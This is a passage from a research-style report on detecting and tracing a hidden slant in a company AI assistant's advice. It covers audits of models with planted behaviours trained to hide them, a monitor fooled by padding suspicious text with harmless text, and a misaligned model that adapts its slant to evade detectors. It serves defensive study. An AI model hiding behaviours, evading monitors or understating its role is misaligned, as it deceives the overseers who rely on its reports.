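The same kind of auditing had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models, so an audit's success depends heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat it. The auditors also raised false alarms. If they had received only underperforming models, their readiness to flag everything odd would have looked like skill.

### Planted preferences and loyalties

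Some of the planted flaws in newer benchmarks are closer to a slant. AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One is scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up, and another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the planted behaviour was right.

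The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model, and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In one version of the model with a slant against AI regulation, the agent found the slant in one of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't include a false alarm rate.

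Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for Fanta in one small model and for owls in another. An auditing agent told to look for preferences found the Fanta preference in 33% of its sessions and the owl preference in 37%. The researchers then attached a small add-on to the original, unbiased model and trained it to imitate the suspect model's output probabilities on unrelated questions. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly learned the most consistent one, the planted preference, and exaggerated it. The agent then found the Fanta preference in every session and the owl preference in 70%.

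The method might suit Northmere because nobody has to guess the topic in advance, but it requires an earlier version of the assistant without the slant. It worked much better than similar methods, and Talaei and colleagues think this is partly because the add-on resembled the way they had planted the preference. A slant from another source might be harder to amplify.

Other planted behaviours have been harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors rarely detected a model's narrow loyalty to one politician, and did only somewhat better when they knew which politician it favoured.

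In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models with hidden behaviours, such as sycophancy or omitting risks, and a clean control for each. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the flawed models from the controls. The researchers then trained a small random fraction of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour. The models that already had the behaviour learned to display it more readily than the controls did. The examples only had to be related to the behaviour, so examples urging rapid deployment of powerful models were enough for a model with a slant against AI regulation. But an auditor still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour, and the researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

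They also found that planting can fail. Of the 13 AuditBench models they checked, only seven showed their stated behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed anything.

### Transcripts inserted into real traffic

Planting can also test whether what a monitor flags reaches a human reader. Anthropic inserted five harmful transcripts, which staff had made in an internal exercise, into a day of ordinary traffic. Its second-stage filter, which discards most of what the monitor flags, surfaced four of them for review. With only five transcripts, the result is compatible with the filter surfacing anywhere from 28% to 99% of such transcripts.

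The test covered only one of the company's two filters. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring how the changes affect the number of real cases they miss, so a result from March may not describe the system in June. On one hard benchmark, the monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 32% when evaluators put long stretches of harmless text before and after the suspicious part, although Anthropic considers that setup less like its real system.

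Northmere should repeat this test every month, because it takes little effort and would expose broken filters and missing logs. It would not help find slants, because a reviewer can't be expected to spot one in a single transcript.

### A trial across the organisation

All of these exercises test one model or one transcript at a time. They don't measure whether a slant spread over thousands of conversations would change what an organisation decides, or whether anyone there would notice. Northmere could test both by planting a known slant in its own assistant. The design that follows is a proposal.

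The planted slant should concern choices that hardly matter, so it should not involve the safety budget. It might concern which of two plotting libraries to use, whether to group a table of results by model or by task, or which of two test suites to run first. Before the trial, people who haven't asked the assistant about a topic would compare the options, and Northmere would drop any pair with a clear winner. A coin toss would then decide which option the assistant favours, because the organisers might otherwise unknowingly choose the one that the assistant or the staff already preferred.

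Northmere could best plant the slant by training a separate copy of the assistant until it leans by the intended amount. If the preference were written into the assistant's standing instructions instead, the assistant might mention it in its reasoning, which would make the slant too easy to catch. Before each run, someone outside the detection teams should use matched prompts to confirm that the copy has the intended slant. Otherwise, Northmere might blame a detector for missing a slant that was never there. Taylor and colleagues had a similar rule, counting an underperforming model only if a password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on some task.

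The trial should assign whole teams at random, because teammates share documents. For each topic, half the teams would get the slanted copy and half the usual assistant. The detectors would see only conversations with the slanted copy, since a real slant would probably leave no unaffected teams for comparison. Separate evaluators would compare the decisions made by the two groups.

Some runs should be shams, in which both halves get the usual assistant. Otherwise, a detector that raised an alarm every time would get a perfect score. Sham runs have no planted slant, but the usual assistant may have a slant of its own. Betley and colleagues found that models' own values can affect their answers, often without any mention of bias. If a detector keeps reporting a slant in the same direction on the same topic during sham runs, Northmere should investigate before calling it a false alarm.

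The detection teams would know the rules of the trial but not its topics, dates, directions or strengths. They also wouldn't be allowed to inspect the assistant's instructions or compare versions of the model. In a real investigation they should do both, so the trial would underestimate their chance of catching an employee who had tampered with the instructions. A referee would hold the schedule. In the sandbagging game, the referee applied winning conditions fixed in advance: at least 90% confidence about every underperforming model, no more than 50% about any benign one, and evidence that was reasonably easy to follow. Northmere could use a simpler rule and count a detection only if the report named the right topic and direction before the run ended.

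| Outcome | How Northmere would measure it |
|---|---|
| Chance of detection | Share of slanted runs detected, separately for each strength |
| Time to detection | Working days until a correct report, with missed runs counted as undetected |
| False alarms | Share of sham runs in which the detector reports a slant |
| Movement in decisions | Difference between the two halves in how many teams choose the favoured option |

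Leaving missed runs out of the second measure would make a poor detector look fast, because it would be averaging only the easy cases.

Northmere also needs to decide in advance when to stop. The referee should end a run at once if the slant spreads to another topic, if a choice turns out expensive or hard to reverse, or if anyone reports harm. If the detectors miss the strongest slant in its first four runs, there is no reason to test weaker ones until someone has found out why. Otherwise the trial should end on a fixed date, even if the results are nearly conclusive.

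### The trial in numbers

Suppose 200 of Northmere's 300 ten-person teams agree to take part. The trial has 16 two-week rounds of six topics each, or 96 runs. Few questions come up often enough to be useful, so the organisers choose 24 topics and use each four times, with a new coin toss and a new random division of teams each time.

Four rounds contain no slant. In the other 12, half of the 72 runs are slanted, and the number varies from round to round so that detectors can't work it out. A fair assistant would recommend each option half the time. In the slanted runs, the assistant recommends the favoured option 55%, 60% or 70% of the time, with 12 runs at each strength. The remaining 60 runs, including those in the four rounds with no slant, are shams. The detectors receive 400 relevant conversations per run, which are treated as independent for simplicity.

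With an accurate judge and a 5% false alarm rate, a standard two-sided test should detect the three strengths of slant about 52%, 98% and almost 100% of the time. If teams follow the assistant 40% of the time, as in the voting model, and otherwise choose each option equally often, the slants should move their decisions by two, four and eight percentage points. The table compares these predictions with invented results.

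| Recommendations for the favoured option | Predicted detections | Invented result | Expected movement in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (sham) | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | None |
| 55% | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 points |
| 60% | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 points |
| 70% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 points |

The false alarms are as expected, but the detector has missed half of the slants at 60%, which is far too many to be bad luck. The judge may be mislabelling answers. If it labels only 75% of them correctly, the apparent slant is halved, so 60% looks like 55% and 55% looks like 52.5%. The detector would then be expected to make about two, six and 12 detections, as in the invented result. Losing half of the logs would have done less damage, leaving about ten detections at 60%. Northmere should therefore start by having people check the judge's labels.

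The judge's errors would also delay detection. With an accurate judge and 40 relevant conversations per working day, a sequential test would take about three days on average to detect the 60% slant. With the apparent slant halved, even a test designed for the smaller figure would need about 470 answers on average, more than a run provides.

The result means that when Northmere's other audits find nothing, they are weaker evidence against a slant than predicted. Suppose the company thought there was a 10% chance of a 60% slant on a real research question, and an audit of the same size with the same judge found nothing. That chance would fall to 0.2% if the audit performed as predicted, but only to about 5.5% at its measured performance.

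Even a trial this long leaves a lot of uncertainty. Six detections in 12 runs are compatible with a true detection rate between 21% and 79%, and three false alarms in 60 runs are compatible with a false alarm rate between 1% and 14%. More sham runs would be easy to add, because they don't require Northmere to change anything. The measured movement in decisions has a margin of error of about four percentage points at each strength. The trial would very probably register the effect of the strongest slant, would have an even chance of registering the middle one and would usually miss the weakest. It can't establish that a 55% slant leaves decisions unaffected. The predicted chance of detecting a 52% slant is only about 13% per run, so a trial of this size would be a poor test of a slant that weak.

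### Consent and deception

The trial deceives people about advice they rely on for their work. Northmere can't tell staff which answers have the slant without ruining the measurement, but it can ask them to consent to the general arrangement. It would tell them that during the coming year the assistant may sometimes favour one of two nearly equal options on minor technical questions. It would also tell them which subjects are off limits, such as health, pay, legal matters, complaints and safety.

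Telling staff about the trial could make them more alert than they would be to a real slant, which would inflate the number of reports they make. It may not change their choices much, since warnings made little difference in the writing experiments. That would be useful for the trial, but it would also mean that telling staff does little to protect them from being steered. Protection therefore has to come mainly from choosing topics on which being steered does no harm.

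Employees may also find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. Refusals should go to someone outside management, and managers should never see who refused. An outside ethics board or staff representatives should approve the topics and have the power to stop the trial. If many teams refuse, the teams that remain may trust the company more than average and follow the assistant more readily, so the measured shift in their decisions might not apply to all staff. Northmere shouldn't make participation compulsory to solve this.

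When the trial ends, participants should learn which of their questions the slant affected and have time to reconsider. Most of them will probably keep their original choices, as with the sponsored books. That is fine if the choice was between two equally good plotting libraries, but it would be a serious problem if the trial had steered people towards a worse research programme and relied on a debriefing to correct this.

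### Harm to real work and restoring the assistant

Small choices can have side effects. If half the teams adopt one file format and half another, somebody may have to write a converter. A bigger concern is that an employee who learns that the company deliberately slanted its assistant may start to doubt its good advice, including on questions the trial didn't cover. Northmere can limit this by publishing the list of topics and the results soon after the trial.

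A trial could also lead staff to dismiss a real slant. If a researcher notices that the assistant keeps favouring behavioural testing, a colleague may say that it is probably the trial. Partly for this reason, the organisation should announce that trials will not plant slants in safety research. The referee should be able to confirm within an hour whether a reported slant was planted, and the security team should treat it as real until then.

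The slanted copies need protection as well, because an employee with access to them could use them to manipulate colleagues. At least two people should have to approve each use, and Northmere should delete the copies afterwards.

Training separate copies makes restoration easier because the usual assistant never changes. Northmere can simply switch every team back to it and use matched prompts to confirm that the planted preference is gone. The documents are harder to deal with, because plans and summaries from slanted conversations remain in shared folders, where the usual assistant may read them and repeat the slant. Northmere should label those documents, clear any memory that the slanted copies saved, and keep the conversations out of the training data for future models. Otherwise a harmless preference for a plotting library could outlast the trial.

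### Crude slants and slants that adapt

The planted slant in this design is crude because its strength and direction stay fixed for two weeks and it affects everyone in the chosen half equally. Like the planted slant, an accidental slant from training doesn't react to detectors, so the trial's detection rates might apply to accidental slants reasonably well if the topics and amount of traffic are comparable. But planted flaws come from narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely.

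A misaligned model could adapt, for example by saving its slant for the few conversations that matter most. Catching the crude slant would then be weak evidence that the detectors could catch the model. Northmere could run a more realistic second trial, in which a red team learns how the detectors did in the first and adjusts the slant between runs, within the same harmless topics and limits on strength. The practice and final rounds of the sandbagging game suggest that the detectors would do much worse. Even this trial would test only what a few people could devise in a limited time, and a capable model might find a strategy they missed.

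A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because a detector that misses a crude 60% slant will probably also miss a subtler one that adapts. Northmere would then have good reason to repair the detector before paying for the harder trial.

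## Tracing which AI conversations shaped a decision

Suppose Northmere discovers in September that its assistant has favoured behavioural testing for six months. Repairing the assistant takes a week, but staff have set research priorities, approved plans and written safety conclusions since March, and the company has to work out which of these to reopen.

How widely the organisation must search depends on where the slant came from. If an employee edited the assistant's instructions on 3 March, only conversations after that date are suspect, and the wording of the edit indicates which topics it affected. A slant from training has been present since staff first used that version of the model, though it may affect only a few topics. If the model is misaligned, decisions on other subjects become suspect too.

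### Decision records as graphs

A decision record lists the documents, people and AI conversations that a decision drew on. It is easiest to search as a graph, with a link wherever one item contributed to another. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general format for such graphs called PROV. Its data model, *Prov-dm*, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge how far to trust it.

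An entity in PROV is a thing, such as a document. An activity, such as a conversation or a meeting, takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or its product. The documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, lists the main links: "used" connects an activity to its inputs, "wasGeneratedBy" an entity to the activity that produced it, "wasDerivedFrom" an entity to an earlier one, and "wasAssociatedWith" an activity to an agent.

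*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes using records like these to hold automated systems to account. One example is a faulty sensor whose readings pass through a chain of systems and cause disruption so far away that nobody connects it to the sensor. With a record of the data flows, an investigator can search backwards from a bad decision to its inputs, or forwards from a bad input to everything it affected. Northmere would start with the forward search, because it already knows about the fault and needs to find out what it affected.

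*Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) lists system configurations among the details worth recording. For an internal assistant, these include the model version and the standing instructions in force during each conversation. Recording them would help distinguish tampering from an unintended effect of training. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models don't specify how to represent accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or human checks. Rejected alternatives matter for detecting a slant in the assistant's advice, because a research plan that the assistant talked someone out of may leave no document behind.

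PROV also allows a set of records to have its own provenance. If Northmere lets the assistant fill in its decision records, the records should at least say so, since a slanted assistant might describe its own contribution as minor.

### From a literature summary to a safety threshold

Northmere has a rule that interpretability researchers must examine any new model that behaves deceptively in more than 1% of behavioural tests. In August its safety committee raised the threshold to 3%, on the grounds that these examinations took weeks and rarely added anything to the tests. A complete set of documents and logs would give this history:

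| Month | Activity | Agents | Used | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Conversation 1 | Researcher, assistant | Nine papers | Literature summary |
| April | Conversation 2 | Team leader, assistant | Literature summary | Six-month plan |
| June | Writing by hand | Test engineer | Six-month plan, test results | Memo on release checks |
| July | Conversation 3 | Committee secretary, assistant | Memo | Committee briefing |
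| August | Committee meeting | Five members | Briefing | Threshold of 3% |

A forward search from Conversation 1 reaches the threshold through the plan, the memo and the briefing. None of the five committee members has read the literature summary, and most don't know it exists.

The test engineer has never used the assistant, but the memo takes its main argument, that interpretability rarely adds anything, from a plan the assistant drafted from its own slanted summary. A detector would correctly classify the memo as human-written, and the engineer could truthfully declare that no AI had helped with it.

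The table also omits conversations among staff. In May, the researcher from Conversation 1 told a committee member over lunch that interpretability results kept failing to replicate. The member repeated this in August, which may have swayed the others more than the briefing did. If the engineer had also heard the argument at lunch instead of reading it in the plan, the graph would contain no path from Conversation 1 to the memo. A missing path therefore doesn't rule out the assistant's influence on a decision.

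### Finding the links

Software can record some links as they happen. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents, partly because one agent's error can spread when its output becomes another's input. The system captures all of this in near real time, along with the rest of a computing workflow. At Northmere, such a system could record that the team leader pasted the summary into Conversation 2. It would miss an answer that someone read on screen and retyped from memory, and a record that someone opened a document is poor evidence that they read it.

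*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents that compares each record with a list of what the record should contain and identifies any missing evidence. Northmere could usefully do the same by adding an entry to its records for discussions outside the meeting, so that any missing information about them would be obvious.

Authors can also declare their use of AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose whether and how they used AI tools for a paper. This covers only the authors' own use, so the test engineer would have nothing to disclose. In Britain, central government departments must publish descriptions of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, but these don't record the history of any one decision. Declarations also depend on honesty, and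 in the ICML trial more than a fifth of the reviewers under the ban admitted anonymously to using AI.

A company can compare stored transcripts with later documents without relying on staff to be candid, and it can do this for past months. This text matching should easily find copied passages. It can also produce false links, because the assistant and an employee may both have quoted the same paper. Its main weakness is that people take ideas from an assistant without taking the words. Bhat and colleagues found that topics from an assistant's suggestions appeared in people's essays even after allowing for the suggested text they had accepted.

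Matching transcripts to recorded speech is even harder. In the customer-service experiment by Riedl and colleagues, the assistant's influence on speech amounted to about a fifth of a shared word per utterance. Investigators can detect an effect that small across many people, but they can't use it to establish where one committee member got a particular argument.

Interviews are probably the only way to find out about the lunch. An investigator could ask each committee member which reasons persuaded them and where they had heard those reasons, then put the same questions to the people they named. This works better than asking whether AI influenced them, because most people in the writing experiments didn't notice that it had. But people may misremember where they heard a reason. If they recalled the source correctly 70% of the time, an investigator would trace a chain of three people correctly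 only about a third of the time (0.7³). Jakesch and colleagues also found that assistants shifted what people remembered thinking beforehand.

Logs and text matching are quick enough to use on every decision, while interviews would take too long for more than a few. Northmere could use logs and text matching to find likely paths from AI conversations to decisions, then interview people about the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, including some with no recorded path.

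### How companies measure AI's part in research

AI developers already measure how much of their research AI does. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that one concern behind Anthropic's measures is a shift from AI collaborating on research to AI leading it, by making more consequential decisions such as which direction to take. But the company's figure of 26% is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't identify the conversations that shaped any particular decision.

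Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty establishing cause and effect on a larger scale. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which used data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's estimate of how much faster the company was improving its models still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. Its attribution of part of that acceleration to AI was even more tentative. An organisation tracing AI's influence on a single committee decision would have far less data.

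OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how agents had changed its researchers' daily work and stated that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A follow-up with the same title (November 2026) measured agent use, researchers' time, lines of code changed and experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

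These findings are some reassurance that people haven't simply handed over control, but they are weak evidence against a slant, because people also made every formal decision in the Northmere history. The team leader chose to ask for a plan, and the committee chose the threshold. A person may do the planning in one session after the assistant has summarised the options in an earlier one.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying the researchers involved after each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or deploying a model. They would report whether AI had generated the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people largely adopted, or raised a concern that changed the decision. They would also rate how crucial the AI had been and describe how people had overseen it. A company could build the survey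 into its existing approval process.

Chan and colleagues warn that such ratings would be subjective and that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's role. Northmere's committee would also understate it, but in good faith. The committee would report that the assistant had drafted the briefing, and probably rate its role as minor because the argument came from an engineer's memo. Asking members to name the documents that persuaded them would add little work and give an investigator somewhere to start.

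### Whether the advice changed the outcome

A path through the graph is evidence that the assistant's advice could have reached the committee, but the committee might have raised the threshold anyway. PROV's links cover use, production and derivation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that they don't directly express whether one piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that requires comparing the contents. Even a summary that supports a decision may not have caused it. *Agent libOS* states this limit for its own records, whose links represent structure and aren't meant to show why something happened.

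Showing that slanted advice caused an outcome requires a comparison in which only the advice is removed. Northmere can make this comparison for the steps that an AI model carried out. *Agent libOS* mentions AttriGuard, which replays an AI agent's work under altered conditions to infer whether an action came from the user's request or from untrusted material that the agent had read. Northmere could similarly rerun Conversation 2 with the repaired assistant, 200 times with the original summary and 200 times with a fair one written by people. If the resulting plan favoured behavioural testing in 140 runs with the original summary and 100 with the fair one, the summary would clearly have affected the draft.

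A committee can't repeat its meeting this way, because its members remember the first one. What Northmere can do is estimate how often a slant of a given size changes outcomes. In the voting model, an independent panel of nine chose behavioural testing 50% of the time without the slant and 54.9% with it. If the slant never pushed a panel towards interpretability, the share of decisions for behavioural testing that would otherwise have gone the other way is

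(54.9 − 50) / 54.9 ≈ 9%

So about nine of 100 such decisions would have been different, but the records wouldn't show which ones. The share is much higher if everyone relied on one document that the assistant had made sure would favour behavioural testing. That raised the probability of the panel choosing behavioural testing from 50% to 90%, so (90 − 50) / 90, or about 44%, of the decisions for behavioural testing would have been different. Decisions that rest on a single shared document are therefore the best to check first.

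### Errors from retracted trials

Medicine offers the best evidence of how far a known fault can spread. By the time a journal retracts a clinical trial, its results may already be in systematic reviews, which combine many trials, and in the guidelines that doctors follow. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials into 847 systematic reviews, which contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses (calculations that pool results from several trials).

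*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* summarises the impact of the retracted trials, which changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, for example from benefit to harm, and changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews reached 157 clinical guideline documents.

In most of the meta-analyses with a documented link to a retracted trial, the trial hadn't changed the direction or significance of the result. A company that treated every linked decision as wrong would overreact badly, but it would miss some serious errors if it assumed its decisions were robust because they drew on many sources.

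The percentages don't apply directly to Northmere. A retracted trial is usually one bad input among several sound ones, whereas a slant may have affected most of the summaries that a committee read. But each slanted summary is accurate and distorts the picture only slightly. Tracing trials is also much easier than tracing advice would be at Northmere, because reviews list the trials they include and anyone with the data can repeat a meta-analysis with one trial left out.

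Only 5% of the reviews were corrected after a paper they cited was retracted. This is the most discouraging figure for a company planning to trace a slant, because the printed citations already showed which reviews were affected. Northmere should make one person responsible for each suspect decision, with a date by which they must confirm or reopen it.

### Choosing what to reopen

Following every link would eventually implicate almost every document. Suppose 10% of Northmere's documents came directly from slanted conversations, and each later document draws on three earlier ones at random. Then 27% of the next generation of documents have at least one slanted source (1 − 0.9³). The share rises to 61% in the generation after that and 94% in the next. Real documents draw on related sources, so the spread would be less even, but a list of everything downstream of the assistant would still be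 too long to use.

Northmere can narrow its review considerably. Decisions in favour of interpretability can stand, since staff made them despite the assistant's slant towards behavioural testing. Decisions with overwhelming support can usually wait, because a small slant mostly matters in close ones. Plans that experiments have since confirmed can usually wait too. The company can rank the remaining close decisions in favour of behavioural testing by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo.

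The threshold change should be among the first decisions investigated, because all five committee members relied on the same briefing and the change makes it less likely that anyone will examine a deceptive model's internals before release. Northmere should restore the 1% threshold while it investigates, which requires only some extra interpretability work. It should also list the models released since August that behaved deceptively in between 1% and 3% of tests. Only those releases skipped an examination because of the new threshold, so the company can examine them now, before it learns why the committee voted as it did.

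### Repeating a decision without the assistant

The most thorough check is to have a new group make the decision again from the original papers and test results, without the assistant. Ideally, none of them would have worked on the documents in the chain. They should not receive the old briefing, because the assistant's summary could still influence their decision.

If the new group reaches a different conclusion, the slant may still not be the cause. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers with no slant involved. To show that a slant had raised the rate of disagreement from 25% to 35%, Northmere would need to repeat about 440 affected decisions and 440 unaffected ones, by the same formula as for comparing two models, which no company is likely to do. Re-checking can therefore lead to a better decision, but it will only occasionally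 show what caused the old one.

The exercise would also take 720 working days, more than three years of one person's time, if nine people spent two days on each of 40 decisions. The new group might make worse decisions in some respects, because it would lose the assistant's good advice along with the slanted advice. In Anthropic's test of next steps in research, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The sample favoured the models, but much of what Northmere's assistant recommended was probably still right.

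### Writing down a judgement first

For future decisions, people can record their views before they consult the assistant. Each committee member would write down a preferred threshold and the main reason for it, read the briefing, then write both down again. This takes perhaps ten minutes, and the difference between the two records is direct evidence of how much the briefing changed their views.

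Participants in the experiment on judging faces also answered first, and they still switched in about a third of the trials where the biased AI disagreed with them. Answering first made the influence easy to measure but didn't prevent it. The committee should reread the first answers before it votes, and ask anyone whose answer has changed a lot to explain why.

A first judgement is independent only if the assistant hasn't already influenced the person in some other way. The committee member who heard about failed replications at lunch would record that as a personal opinion. This method also doesn't help with the past six months, because nobody wrote down their first judgements then.

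### Asking another supplier's model

A model from another company could write a second briefing in minutes. Northmere should give it the original papers and let it search for others, because a model working from the slanted summary will repeat its omissions. Staff could then compare which studies each briefing includes and how it treats their weaknesses.

A disagreement between the two briefings would be useful, particularly if Northmere suspected tampering. Models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, and both briefings could have the same slant, so agreement would be less reassuring.

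For an AI company, this check also means giving its research plans and unreleased test results to a competitor. The company could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, though such a model may be less capable.

### Secrecy and surveillance

A good decision record would be valuable to a competitor or a spy, since it would reveal what a company plans to do, why, and whose opinion counts. Chan and colleagues rate their survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments collect the results confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

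Outside evaluators embedded in a company could inspect a record that the company won't publish. In September, Anthropic announced plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could report how many decisions the company had traced, reopened and changed without revealing what the decisions were.

Employees have more to lose from tracing than from the statistical audits, because the audits can work without names, while a decision record has to identify who read what and who persuaded whom. Chan and colleagues also propose using software to classify the activity on researchers' screens, and they acknowledge that employees may have privacy concerns. Northmere would have to go further and record informal speech to capture the conversation at lunch. Staff would reasonably object, and many would have their frank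 conversations elsewhere, leaving the record less complete than before.

Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. Northmere could therefore log everything the assistant writes and where the text goes, but ask people about their sources only for a published list of important decisions, and keep the answers out of performance reviews. Some influence would still spread through speech and leave no trace, so the company should occasionally redo an important decision even when its record shows no link to the assistant.
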